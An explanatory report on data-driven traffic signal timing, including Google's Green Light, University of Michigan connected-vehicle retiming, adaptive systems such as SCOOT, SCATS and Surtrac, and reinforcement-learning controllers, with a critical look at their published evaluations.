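Retiming a fixed signal plan requires good data on ordinary weekday traffic rather than a forecast of the next hour. Authorities usually get this data from costly manual counts, but two advisory systems get it from the movements of phones or connected cars. Google offers its system, Green Light, to cities around the world, and University of Michigan researchers have tried theirs in Oakland County, near Detroit.

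### From Maps traces to a recommendation

Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* explains that Green Light uses anonymised location data from Google Maps to infer a junction where vehicles repeatedly slow and stop, and then to work out the timing of its lights. If queues on one approach start moving every 90 seconds, for example, the cycle is probably 90 seconds long. Google Research's project website, *Green Light*, lists the other settings Google infers: how green time is divided, the order of the greens, the transition time between them, coordination with other signals, and whether detectors influence the timing.

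A city does not have to give Google its timing plans or a connection to its signals. Vancouver, which joined in July 2026, provides neither, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Vancouver pays nothing and can leave with 60 days' notice.

Most recommendations are small. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, gives a typical one in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*: "Reduce phase 1 by 5 seconds and add 5 seconds to phase 3." Others change the offset between two neighbouring signals. Engineers get a notification with a link to a dashboard, which shows the proposed change, the traffic trends behind it and the phases that Google believes the junction has. They can reject the change, or accept it and enter the new timing with the city's own tools, which Google says can take as little as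 five minutes. About two weeks after the change, the dashboard adds an analysis of its effect and a recommendation to keep or undo it.

Green Light was running in 12 cities in October 2023, 18 in May 2025 and about 20 in July 2026. The number of cities is a poor measure of how widely it is used, because some cities have retimed far more junctions than others. Quebec City had retimed 13 junctions with Google's help by 2025, while Boston has retimed more than a quarter of its 900 junctions.

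### Up to 30 per cent fewer stops

Google's best-known figures come from *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023), in which a company vice president wrote that early numbers showed a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. According to a footnote, Google compared traffic before and after changes made in tests in 2022 and 2023, and averaged the results from coordinated junctions. It calculated emissions with a US Department of Energy model rather than measuring them, and treated all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle.

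These figures are a poor guide to what a typical recommendation achieves. They come from coordinated junctions, where a better offset can remove many stops, and Google told Scientific American that it had picked test sites to avoid bus lanes, cycle lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. The footnote mentions no comparison with junctions whose timing was unchanged, so a seasonal change in traffic could be counted as an effect of the new timing. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (May 2025) repeated the claim and still attributed it to "early numbers". By then Boston alone had retimed 114 junctions, compared with 70 across all the cities when Google first published the figures.

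The emissions figure also applies only to junctions. Scientific American cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that congestion causes about 2 per cent of US transport emissions, and points out that faster journeys may encourage people to drive more.

Google's researchers have published parts of their method. In *Quantitative Approach for Coordination, at Scale, of Signalized Intersection Pairs* (Haddad, Tur and colleagues, 2024), they take two neighbouring signals with different cycle lengths, estimate travel times and emissions for each possible offset, then give both signals a common cycle and the best offset. In a field test in Jakarta, average travel time fell from 14.6 to 9.5 seconds, a large improvement, but the signals had not been coordinated before.

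The closest thing to an outside evaluation comes from Boston, which worked with the traffic data company INRIX. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that junctions retimed in the second phase of the pilot had an average of 13.5 per cent less delay and 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops. The announcement describes no comparison group either. Franklin-Hodge later gave an average delay reduction of 13 per cent and said the city had reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse. It is unclear whether his average includes those locations. If it excludes them, the average across all retimed locations is closer to 9 per cent.

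Even 9 per cent would be worthwhile for a free service that needs no new equipment. But a third is a high failure rate for recommendations that engineers had already reviewed, and a city that did not check the results would have kept the changes that failed.

### Why engineers said no

Green Light deduces a junction's signal phases from vehicle movements, and Franklin-Hodge writes that it occasionally gets them wrong, especially where many roads meet. A recommendation to take five seconds from phase 3 makes no sense if phase 3 serves a different movement from the one Green Light deduced. An engineer who knows the junction can see this error on the dashboard before any signal timings change.

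More often, the problem is that the recommendation is meant only to reduce stops for drivers. A longer cycle near a Boston train station might move cars better, but it would make pedestrians wait longer to cross a street where most users are on foot. Boston also gives a 45-foot crossing at least 20 seconds, so the engineer cannot cut five seconds from a 22-second phase there, even if the side street is nearly empty.

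Transport for Greater Manchester told Scientific American that its engineers often ignored Google's advice. They had deliberately set many signals to favour bus routes or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential streets. A system that evaluates signals by counting stops rates these settings as bad timing.

The same conflict can arise wherever a city uses red lights to slow traffic. Aleksandar Stevanovic, a traffic engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, gives school zones as an example. Fortune's *With 'virtual speed bumps,' these cities have reduced crashes* (2026) describes Albuquerque's "rest on red" signals, which stop drivers who speed, while slower drivers meet fewer reds. A Green Light recommendation to remove those stops would defeat the purpose of the signals.

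A change that helps one junction can also harm the next. Green Light coordinates neighbouring signals but does not analyse whole corridors or networks. Franklin-Hodge warns that a local improvement could move a queue to a junction with less room for it, where it would block other traffic. Seattle's transport department reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit, but did not say what had gone wrong.

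Other recommendations were useful because they pointed to faults. Some of the delays that Green Light found in Boston came from broken detectors or wrongly configured plans. The right response was to fix these faults, since a new split would only have compensated for them temporarily.

### How a few cars reveal a queue

The Michigan researchers have published their method in much more detail. *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) uses data from General Motors cars that report their position and speed about every three seconds. These cars made up roughly 7 per cent of traffic, so in most signal cycles a given lane had one tracked car or none.

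One car's movement still gives information about other vehicles. If the car stops about 100 feet from the junction, at least three or four vehicles are probably in front of it, according to the University of Michigan's *Optimized traffic signal timing approach cuts delays 20%, real-world test shows*. If it drives through without stopping, no queue was in its way. Wang and colleagues summarize each trip through a junction with three numbers: the time the car would have arrived if nothing had slowed it, the place where it stopped, and the time it left. The car's delay is the difference between the two times.

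They then pool data from many days into a single cycle, placing each tracked car at the second of the cycle when it arrived. This is possible because a fixed-time signal repeats the same cycle for hours. With a 90-second cycle, the period from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. contains 200 cycles, and the same period over 15 weekdays contains 3,000. If ten cars arrive per cycle and 7 per cent are tracked, the pooled cycle includes about 2,100 cars.

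To estimate total traffic from the tracked cars, the model needs to know what share of vehicles they represent. Simplified to one vehicle per time step, the calculation is:

a(t) = n(t) / (N × φ)

Here n(t) is the number of tracked cars that arrived at second t of the cycle, N is the number of cycles and φ is the share of vehicles that are tracked. a(t) is the probability that any vehicle, tracked or not, arrives at that second. If 18 tracked cars arrived at second 40 over 3,000 cycles, a tracked share of 6 per cent gives a probability of 0.10, and a share of 3 per cent gives 0.20.

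Nobody knows φ exactly, but the tracked cars' average delay provides a way to find it. The model feeds the estimated arrivals into a simple queue:

queue now = queue one step ago + arrivals − departures

At each step, a waiting vehicle departs if the light is green. A smaller φ means more traffic, longer queues and more delay. Wang and colleagues adjust φ until the delay in the model equals the delay the tracked cars experienced. The model then gives the probability of every queue length at every second of the cycle.

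The probabilistic time-space diagram displays this result. An ordinary time-space diagram plots each vehicle's distance against time as a line, which is flat while the vehicle is stopped. In the probabilistic version, a line is darker where a vehicle is more likely to be. The dark area before the stop line shows how far the average queue reaches and when it clears.

The signal's timing is an input to the model, so the researchers can change an offset or a split and predict the new delay and number of stops. The software searches for the timing with the lowest combined total of delay and stops. In the researchers' examples, one stop counts as 10 seconds of delay. Wang and colleagues note that an authority could choose another goal, such as priority for a particular movement.

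On one road, the queues in the model overlapped with those in the pooled traces by about 70 per cent on average. This is a weak test because the model was calibrated on the same traces. An independent vehicle count would have been a stronger one. The method also assumes that General Motors cars are a random sample of traffic and that average demand stays below capacity. Above capacity, the queue keeps growing, so there is no average cycle to reconstruct.

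### The Birmingham field test

Wang and colleagues monitored all 34 signalised junctions in Birmingham, Michigan, most of which had no detectors. More than three quarters had not been retimed in over two years. The software identified possible improvements on two of the city's three main corridors and at two isolated junctions. The Road Commission for Oakland County entered the new plans by hand on 31 March and 1 April 2022, and the researchers compared three weeks of weekday data from before and after.

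| | Delay per vehicle at each junction | Change in delay | Change in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams Road, morning peak | 13.9 to 10.9 s | −22.1% | −28.7% |
| Adams Road, all periods | 13.9 to 12.2 s | −12.2% | −18.5% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, midday | 17.7 to 17.9 s | +0.9% | −8.5% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, all periods | 18.3 to 17.6 s | −3.8% | −10.8% |

The paper's headline figures of "up to" 20 per cent less delay and 30 per cent fewer stops match the morning peak on Adams Road. In its news release, the University of Michigan dropped the "up to" and reported a 20 to 30 per cent decrease in stops, which is larger than the decrease on either corridor over the whole day. Delay on Adams Road fell by an average of 1.7 seconds per vehicle at each junction, or about 10 seconds for a driver who passes through all six.

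The trial had no comparison road with unchanged signal plans, so the result also reflects any change in traffic between March and April. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan team, told Scientific American that such figures depend entirely on the baseline, and that Birmingham improved so much because its fixed plans were out of date.

### A contest with a consultant on Telegraph Road

A later trial for the Michigan Department of Transportation had a stronger baseline. In *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Jerome, Wang and colleagues (2025) retimed seven junctions on a 2.5-mile stretch of Telegraph Road in Pontiac. A consultant had recently retimed the same junctions from traffic counts. For a fair comparison, the researchers designed their first plan with data from before the consultant's changes.

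These signals are partly actuated. The main road gets green at a fixed point in each cycle, or sooner if the side street runs out of cars. The researchers therefore had to estimate when each green actually began, by working back from when the first tracked car in the queue moved off.

They limited each change in green time to 4 seconds, because taking green from one movement makes more of its drivers wait and the model might underestimate this. Pedestrian minimums were a fixed constraint. The road commission reviewed and installed every plan. The first went live in March 2025 and a revised one in July. All changes are relative to October 2023:

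| | Consultant | Michigan, first plan | Michigan, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, all movements | −13.7% | −17.4% | −16.3% |
| Stops, all movements | −14.9% | −20.4% | −18.6% |
| Delay, main road only | −14.5% | −17.2% | −11.9% |
| Delay, all movements, 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | −1.2% | −16.7% | −13.8% |
| Delay, all movements, 3 to 7 p.m. | −20.9% | −15.1% | −12.1% |

The summary and conclusions give results only for the first plan. The revised plan did slightly worse overall and fell behind the consultant's on the main road. Culvert repairs had closed lanes until mid-July, so its score comes from about a week in summer, and the timing may explain the decline. The consultant's plan was tested in March 2024, a year before the first Michigan plan, and traffic may have changed in between. Jerome and colleagues say that one study cannot settle which method is better.

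Most of the Michigan system's advantage came around midday. The consultant had lengthened the midday cycle from 100 to 120 seconds, while the Michigan model predicted that 100 was still best. Huron Street, which crosses Telegraph Road, also ran on a 100-second cycle, so keeping that cycle on Telegraph Road allowed the signals on the two roads to stay coordinated. Westbound delay on Huron Street fell by almost 40 seconds, partly because an offset chosen for Telegraph Road happened to suit Huron Street too.

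This casts some doubt on the Birmingham results. Wang and colleagues left side streets out of that evaluation on the grounds that changing offsets did not affect them. But on Huron Street, a new offset had a large effect, which could just as easily have been harmful.

### The county rollout and its price

By November 2025, the road commission had installed Michigan timings at 13 more junctions. The University of Michigan's *Faster commutes in Oakland County* (2025) reports that delay fell by 30 per cent and stops by 40 per cent at four signals on 8 Mile Road, and that both fell by 20 per cent at nine signals on 12 Mile Road. The researchers had scanned more than 1,400 junctions to find the 30 to 40 that would benefit most, so the average junction would probably gain much less. Liu, his colleague Zachary Jerome and the university have a financial interest in Connected Traffic Intelligence,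 the start-up that will sell the system.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026), repeats these results without a new evaluation and mistakes 8 Mile Road for "an eight-mile roadway". It estimates a saving of about $2,000 per junction compared with conventional retiming, but it does so by subtracting the system's yearly cost of $2,500 from a one-off retiming cost of up to $4,500. An authority that pays $4,500 for retiming every two years spends $2,250 a year, and one that retimes every five years spends $900. The Michigan system would cost more in both cases, although it would also allow new timings every few weeks.

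The estimate from Telegraph Road is more useful because it compares the costs of two retimings, $2,754 per junction with the Michigan method and $4,210 with the consultant's. The estimate includes an assumed $1,600 fee for the software's analysis. The Michigan transport department retimes its signals only about once every ten years, so a cheaper retiming could matter more to it than a slightly better one.

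### What review catches and what it is too slow for

Oakland County's engineers gave the Michigan researchers the real signal settings, and the Telegraph Road plans met minimum pedestrian crossing times before anyone reviewed them. Google has to guess the settings, and only the engineer reviewing a recommendation accounts for the city's priorities. Engineers reviewing Google's plans in Boston or Manchester therefore have to catch more problems, including mistakes about how the signal works.

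Many errors do little harm because the process is slow. A burst of faulty location data cannot change a signal the same evening, and a poor plan that passes review usually delays each driver by only a few seconds until someone reverses it. Planning Magazine's *Green Means Go* reports that Seattle considered the project very low risk because Google has no connection to the city's systems. The check after a change covers less than the review before it. Google's impact report measures stops and traffic flow, so an engineer who relied on it alone would not learn that pedestrians now wait longer.

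Neither system can respond to a crash. Pooling data over weeks makes a 7 per cent sample usable but also hides anything unusual. An hour-long blockage on one day makes up 1 of the 75 midday hours in a three-week sample, and any new plan would arrive long after the road had cleared. Jerome and colleagues suggest that live data could reveal an overloaded movement if several tracked cars failed to get through within three to five minutes. But with ten arrivals per 90-second cycle and 7 per cent of cars tracked, only one or two tracked cars would arrive in that time.

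Cities that need faster changes must use adaptive signals or have staff adjust the timings. Boston's traffic management centre retimes some junctions with Google's help, and also typically makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month.

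## Signals that retime themselves: SCOOT, SCATS, Surtrac and a pilot in San Anselmo

Adaptive signals change their timings too often for an engineer to review each change. In an example from *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), a network of 50 junctions with three phases each and a 90-second cycle involves some 6,000 decisions an hour about when to change a light. Engineers therefore set limits in advance and step in if the results look wrong.

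SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac all calculate signal timings from models and rules that engineers wrote. In many cities a controller trained by reinforcement learning would have to replace one of these systems, so it would need to improve on their record on real streets.

### SCOOT's small, frequent changes

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) in 1973. Its detectors are at the upstream end of each street, ideally just past the previous junction. SCOOT adds the usual driving time to the time of detection to predict when vehicles will reach the stop line. In its model, vehicles that arrive on red join a queue, which empties on green at a rate engineers have entered for that approach.

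This forecast reaches only as far ahead as the drive from the detector to the signal. Earlier systems calculated a whole new plan every ten minutes or more, so they had to predict average traffic for that long, and random variation made this difficult. Switching plans also disrupted traffic for two or more cycles. SCOOT instead adjusts the current plan in small steps, which DETR's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from what was then Britain's transport department, describes:

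| Setting | How often SCOOT reviews it | Size of change | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | before every phase change | 1 to 4 s | relieve the most heavily loaded approach |
| Offset | once per cycle | 4 s | reduce delay and stops on adjoining streets |
| Cycle | every 5 minutes, or 2.5 when cycles are lengthening fast | 4, 8 or 16 s | keep the busiest junction about 90% saturated |

The degree of saturation is the traffic on an approach as a percentage of the maximum its green time can serve. At 90 per cent, a junction has a little spare capacity for random surges.

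Small steps also limit the harm from bad data. One wrong decision moves a green by a few seconds, and SCOOT usually identifies a faulty detector before the timings go seriously wrong. However, SCOOT carries only part of each split change over to later cycles, so a complete redistribution of green takes several minutes. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists larger split changes among the new features of version 7.

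### How SCATS measures a full green

Engineers in New South Wales developed SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, in 1974. It now runs at more than 60,000 junctions, according to SCATS's *Move Smarter*. Its detectors are at the stop line, where they measure the gaps between vehicles as well as counting them. When a queue is moving off, the gaps are short and regular. Longer gaps mean that some of the green is going to waste. In simplified form:

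degree of saturation = (green time − wasted time) / green time

SCATS makes small changes to green times from cycle to cycle to keep conflicting approaches about equally saturated, as Brown explains in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, drawing on interviews with two SCATS engineers. For example, if the main road has 40 seconds of green and wastes 10, it is 75 per cent saturated. If the side street has 20 seconds and wastes 1, it is 95 per cent saturated. Moving 3 seconds of green from the main road to the side street brings them to about 81 and 83 per cent.

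Stop-line detectors miss vehicles still queuing after a full green. SCOOT's upstream detectors register a queue only if it stretches back to them.

SCATS also adjusts cycles and offsets, and can link neighbouring junctions or separate them, which engineers call marriage and divorce. Engineers specify the traffic conditions that trigger these changes, such as a high volume on the main road, and try to avoid triggering them at fixed times of day. Linked junctions must share a cycle length, so separating them when traffic is light lets a quiet junction run a shorter cycle.

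### Surtrac's schedule of approaching vehicles

Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, sets timings with a small computer in each signal cabinet instead of a central one. Each computer groups approaching vehicles into clusters and treats each cluster as a job, like a part waiting for a machine in a factory. It then looks for the order of jobs with the least total delay.

For example, the main road is green and three cars are waiting on the side street, where they need 6 seconds to clear. A group of ten cars is approaching on the main road and needs 20 seconds to pass. Each change of phase takes 5 seconds. The table adds up how long all the cars wait before their group can move:

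| Decision | Group is 4 s away | Group is 12 s away |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the main road's green until the group has passed | 87 s | 111 s |
| Serve the side street first | 135 s | 55 s |

Making the best choice requires eight seconds' notice, which an actuated signal would often not have because it reacts to vehicles already near the light.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of clusters. Surtrac builds schedules one cluster at a time. When several partial schedules serve the same clusters and end on the same phase, it keeps only the one with the least delay (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). This makes the search fast enough to repeat every second while looking up to two minutes ahead.

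Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles its schedule will release towards them. The neighbours add these vehicles to the ones their own detectors register, make their schedules and send out forecasts in turn. Each schedule is based on neighbouring junctions keeping to theirs, which they sometimes don't. Surtrac therefore has extra rules to stop neighbouring schedules from oscillating and to change phases early when a queue is likely to block the junction behind it.

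### The Pittsburgh pilot

In 2012, Smith and colleagues tested Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. They drove the 12 busiest routes repeatedly, under the old control in March and under Surtrac in June:

| Period | Previous control at eight of the nine junctions | Travel time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | coordinated plan | −30% | −48% |
| Midday | actuated, uncoordinated | −33% | −50% |
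| Afternoon rush | coordinated plan | −23% | −36% |
| Evening | actuated, uncoordinated | −18% | −28% |
| Overall | | −26% | −41% |

This was a tougher test for Surtrac than many such comparisons, because the coordinated plans dated from early 2011 and were only about a year old, and traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June. But Surtrac's developers ran the test themselves, with only three drives per period under each system and one extra on a Friday afternoon. The ninth junction, at the centre of the district, had run a single fixed plan with no link to the others. It got cameras and a radio connection along with Surtrac, so some of the gain may come from the connection alone.

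Travel also got worse on some routes, and only eight of the 12 improved in the morning, afternoon and evening periods. Smith and colleagues suggest that the old morning plan had favoured Penn Circle, the road used by three of the four routes that got worse. They did not measure pedestrians' waiting times, and listed faster service for pedestrians as a future improvement. By 2022 Pittsburgh was extending Surtrac to eight major corridors, according to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022).

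### How an old plan inflates the result

SCOOT's first trials set a stricter standard. Before the main test in Glasgow in 1979, engineers counted traffic at all 40 junctions and calculated new fixed-time plans, so the test compared SCOOT with good, up-to-date plans. Instrumented cars then drove 16 routes for about ten working days under each system. SCOOT reduced travel time by about 6 per cent, which Hunt and colleagues estimate means 12 per cent less delay at signals.

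On Foleshill Road in Coventry, travel time fell by a similar 5.5 per cent, but delay fell by 27 per cent. The signals there are almost three times as far apart, so drivers spend less of the journey waiting, and the same saving is a larger share of that waiting time. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the travel time figure or the delay figure. In Coventry's Spon End district, SCOOT made no significant difference. Across all three areas, Hunt and colleagues put the average reduction in delay at about 12 per cent.

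Few authorities have fixed-time plans as fresh as Glasgow's were. In Leicester, new plans for 39 signals cut peak journey times by about 16 per cent compared with plans calculated six years earlier, without any adaptive control. DETR's leaflet estimates that fixed plans go out of date by about 3 per cent a year. If delay grows at that rate and SCOOT achieves 12 per cent less delay than a fresh plan, a before-and-after study would find:

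| Age of old plan | Delay saved by a new fixed plan | Delay saved by SCOOT |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 12% |
| 3 years | 8% | 19% |
| 5 years | 14% | 24% |
| 10 years | 26% | 35% |

Where SCOOT replaces a ten-year-old plan, ordinary retiming would have achieved about three quarters of its apparent benefit. The published results for other cities do not show how much retiming alone would have achieved. SCOOT reduced delay by 14 per cent in Toronto and by 20 and 38 per cent in two parts of São Paulo, compared with whatever plans were already running. SCATS's owner advertises 28 per cent less travel time, and Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* gives 21 per cent for the same system, but neither describes the old signals.

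An old plan can still be a fair baseline if the authority would have kept it. Good fixed plans take one to two weeks of staff time per junction, and Toronto estimated that updating all of its plans would take 30 person-years. The University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* (2024) notes that some municipalities leave signals alone for decades. Such an authority gets the full saving in the last column, but updating its fixed plans would also achieve much of that saving.

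Adaptive control has a clearer advantage when traffic is unusual. After a baseball game in Toronto, SCOOT reduced delay by 61 per cent. A new fixed plan based on average weekdays would not have helped much with that traffic.

### Where adaptive control made traffic worse

Omaha, Nebraska, installed an adaptive signal system on Dodge Street, where the signals were already well timed. Sharma, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor*, found no improvement at first. After the city adjusted the system, travel times were still higher than under the old plan, usually by less than 10 per cent. The system performed worst when traffic exceeded the road's capacity, and the city switched it off in the afternoon peak.

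The Omaha report is inconsistent about the side streets. According to its abstract, delay there rose in most scenarios, but according to its executive summary, delay fell at most junctions in the peaks after the adjustment. The system shortened its cycles when traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 lockdown. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system can adapt to unusual conditions but cannot outperform good fixed timings in ordinary traffic.

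Another adaptive system, SPOT, had already performed poorly in Omaha. In a 1999 evaluation listed by FHWA, it increased travel time, delay and stops on one street there. Traffic on that street changed suddenly and unpredictably, and adaptive control is supposed to help in those conditions.

The largest of these evaluations covered eight Florida corridors that used two commercial systems, InSync and SynchroGreen. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) reports that average travel time fell by 9 per cent. At the busiest junctions, queues on the main road shrank by 16 per cent, but queues on minor streets grew by 17 per cent, which would not show up in a test that only sends cars up and down the main road.

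In Gainesville, traffic got worse and the agency removed the system. That corridor had 8.3 signals per mile, while the others had at most 4.5. The Florida researchers found that adaptive control worked better where junctions were further apart, side streets were quiet and demand was high but below capacity. Staff at all eight sites considered it effective outside peak hours, but only some considered it effective during the peaks.

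*Adaptive Signal Control V* reports better results from Park City, Utah, where SCATS consistently reduced travel times compared with the earlier coordinated plans at 14 junctions. The study also measured delay on side streets.

FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* compares 12 days of adaptive control by an existing system in Mesa, Arizona, with the next six days, when evaluators switched it off and ran ordinary coordinated plans. Travel times were somewhat more reliable with the ordinary plans on two pairs of routes, and about the same on the other four. This kind of test takes little effort and avoids comparing different seasons.

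### San Anselmo's 30 per cent

In August 2025, the small Californian town of San Anselmo installed an AI-based controller at the Hub, a junction of three main roads considered the most congested in Marin County. Cameras track cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions. The software simulates how traffic will move next, up to ten times a second, and picks the best timing from a list of permitted signal plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic at the Hub fell by about 30 per cent, saving drivers a combined 91 hours.

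The department's entry omits who measured this, for how long and against what baseline. According to Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, an initial analysis by Roundabout Technologies, which sells the system, found that peak-hour waiting times fell by over 30 per cent. Scott Schneider, the town's assistant public works director, called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating a 2023 traffic study for a proper comparison. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, his superior, Sean Condry, put the reduction at about 25 per cent between 4 and 6 p.m.

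Condry also said that the system saves 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which is 5 seconds per vehicle. If that were 30 per cent of the average wait, drivers would previously have waited only about 17 seconds, but Condry described typical delays of a few minutes. The figures are more consistent if nearly all the saving occurs at peak times. The 30 per cent would then apply to only a few hours of the day, which the department's summary does not mention.

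The age of the old timings is unclear. *San Anselmo Sir Francis Drake Blvd*, from the Bay Area's regional transport agency, MTC, describes an earlier retiming of the corridor that applied California's 2012 signal standards. If the Hub still ran on those timings in 2025, the baseline could have been about a decade old. The pilot also introduced new cameras that see far up the road at the same time as the new software, so the result does not separate their effects.

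The published figure also covers only the Hub, so it leaves out any extra time that cars leaving the Hub sooner may spend waiting at the next light. Condry said the town had never managed to coordinate the Hub because helping one direction caused problems in another. A junction that difficult probably has more room for improvement than an average one. The town nevertheless began extending the system to all 12 of its signals before it had finished the new study.

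The low price helps explain that decision. The Hub cost about $30,000 to equip and costs about $12,000 a year to run, and the other junctions should cost less than half as much. The University of Michigan puts the cost of a conventional adaptive installation at up to $50,000 per junction. A saving much smaller than 30 per cent could still justify the expense.

Nearby Tiburon is setting up a better test of adaptive signals than Hayward's. City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports that morning speeds rose from 16 to 22 mph in one direction, but the city had made other infrastructure changes along with the adaptive signals, so the signals may not explain the whole gain. The Ark's *Adaptive signal pilot at Trestle Glen won't come until spring* reports that consultants in Tiburon began recording traffic in August 2026, months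 before any equipment could be installed, so the town will at least have a recent baseline.

### What operators set, and how they take over

Engineers set limits in advance on what an adaptive system may change. In SCOOT they enter minimum greens, the order of the phases, and the shortest permitted cycle, typically 30 to 40 seconds, and the longest, typically 90 to 120 seconds. They also choose which junctions share a cycle. Weightings let them favour a street with many buses, and a function called gating holds traffic back on chosen approaches when a sensitive area fills up.

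The longest permitted cycle matters most to pedestrians. If a crossing shows a 7-second walk signal once per cycle, someone who arrives at a random moment waits 23 seconds on average with a 60-second cycle and 53 seconds with a 120-second one. SCOOT's original measure of performance counts vehicles' delays and stops, so pedestrians' waits affect the signal timings only through limits like this one. Version 7 can also adjust the length of the walk signal to the number of people crossing.

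SCATS operators can impose a cycle length at a set time of day. Ken McCallum, one of the system's programmers, told Brown that a person's local knowledge is better than anything the detectors can measure. Operators also have to revise the settings when the road network changes, for example after a new motorway opens.

An operator can take over from SCOOT by putting its junctions back on a fixed-time plan. Engineers can also switch off the split, offset and cycle adjustments separately, junction by junction, while the rest of the network keeps adapting. Fire stations can request a run of green lights along a set route. Surtrac leaves the ordinary signal controller in place to enforce minimum and maximum green times and safe transitions. It stores its settings separately from the old ones, so staff can easily restore the previous control.

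Knowing when to take over is harder. SCOOT calculates total delay and total demand across the network, and a jump in delay without a matching rise in demand suggests a crash or a blockage. This comparison doesn't reveal a bad setting. In Spon End, SCOOT ran a separate green arrow for right turns in every cycle all day, although drivers needed it only in the morning peak, and journeys through the junction took 15 per cent longer. At another junction, engineers had ruled out the shorter cycle that limited how long pedestrian calls held up traffic, which added 11 per cent to journey times in the evening peak.

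SCOOT was working as designed at both junctions, but people had chosen its settings badly. The engineers found the errors because survey cars had timed journeys street by street. After they changed the settings, traffic at the first junction was only 2 per cent slower than under the old control, and traffic at the second was 3 per cent faster.

DETR's leaflet says SCOOT does not need an operator's full-time attention, but adaptive signals still need regular work. Elefteriadou and colleagues recommend at least five days of training, additional staff, and routine checks of detectors and cameras. An authority that buys an adaptive system because it has too few staff to retime its signals may therefore struggle to maintain it.

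## Reinforcement learning for signals: from simulator to street

A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL), unlike SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac, learns when to change a light by controlling simulated traffic, often for thousands of simulated hours. Engineers can then copy the finished policy to the street. Such policies do well in simulators but perform worse on the street, because detectors fail, signals can respond late, and drivers do not behave like simulated ones. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

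### What a learned controller observes and chooses

A controller may observe vehicle counts and how long the current green has lasted. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2021) lists queue lengths, waiting time and total delay as other possible inputs. The policy has no information beyond its inputs, so if the detectors cover only the last 50 metres before the stop line, it cannot distinguish a 200-metre queue from a 50-metre one.

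Designs differ in what the policy can change. Kwesiga and colleagues let it pick any permitted pair of phases next, which gives it a lot of freedom, but drivers cannot rely on a familiar order. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order fixed. Its policy can only lengthen or shorten the next green, for example by 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, or leave it unchanged. The small steps allow fine adjustment, and the large ones allow a quick response to a surge in traffic.

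The reward is usually a penalty for queues or delay, so training favours whatever reduces that penalty, whether or not the road authority wanted it.

### How deep Q-learning trains a controller

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate, from the observation, a Q-value for each available choice. The Q-value is the total reward expected if the controller makes that choice now and the best available choices afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After training, the controller makes the choice with the highest Q-value.

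The first Q-values are close to random, and the simulator provides the corrections. After each decision, the training program compares the network's estimate with a target:

target = reward received + γ × highest Q-value in the new situation

The factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, the controller decides every 10 seconds, and the reward is minus the number of waiting vehicles. The network gives a Q-value of −50 for keeping the main road green and −46 for switching to the side street, so the controller switches. Ten seconds later, eight vehicles are waiting and the highest Q-value is −40. The target is −8 + 0.9 × (−40), or −44. The estimate of −46 was slightly too low, so the program adjusts the network to move it closer to −44. After many such corrections, the estimates for earlier decisions reflect the jams they led to.

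The controller also has to try choices it currently rates as bad, because otherwise it could not correct a rating that was wrong. During training, it therefore makes some choices at random. On a street, those choices would delay real drivers.

Other methods adjust the policy directly. Kwesiga and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the network returns a probability for each choice. Training raises the probability of choices that turned out better than a second network had predicted, and lowers the rest. PPO's training objective stops improving once a probability has moved more than 20 per cent from its old value in one update, which prevents a few unusual minutes from changing the whole policy.

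Training ran for 5,000 simulated hours, about seven months of round-the-clock traffic. Even the policy that learned fastest needed almost 500 hours to settle, so training from scratch at a real junction would be slow as well as risky.

### Max-pressure, a rule that needs no training

Max-pressure control is a demanding baseline for learned controllers because it also reacts to queues but needs only one subtraction per phase. A phase's pressure is the number of vehicles queuing for it upstream of the signal minus the number queuing on the downstream roads it feeds. At each decision, the controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

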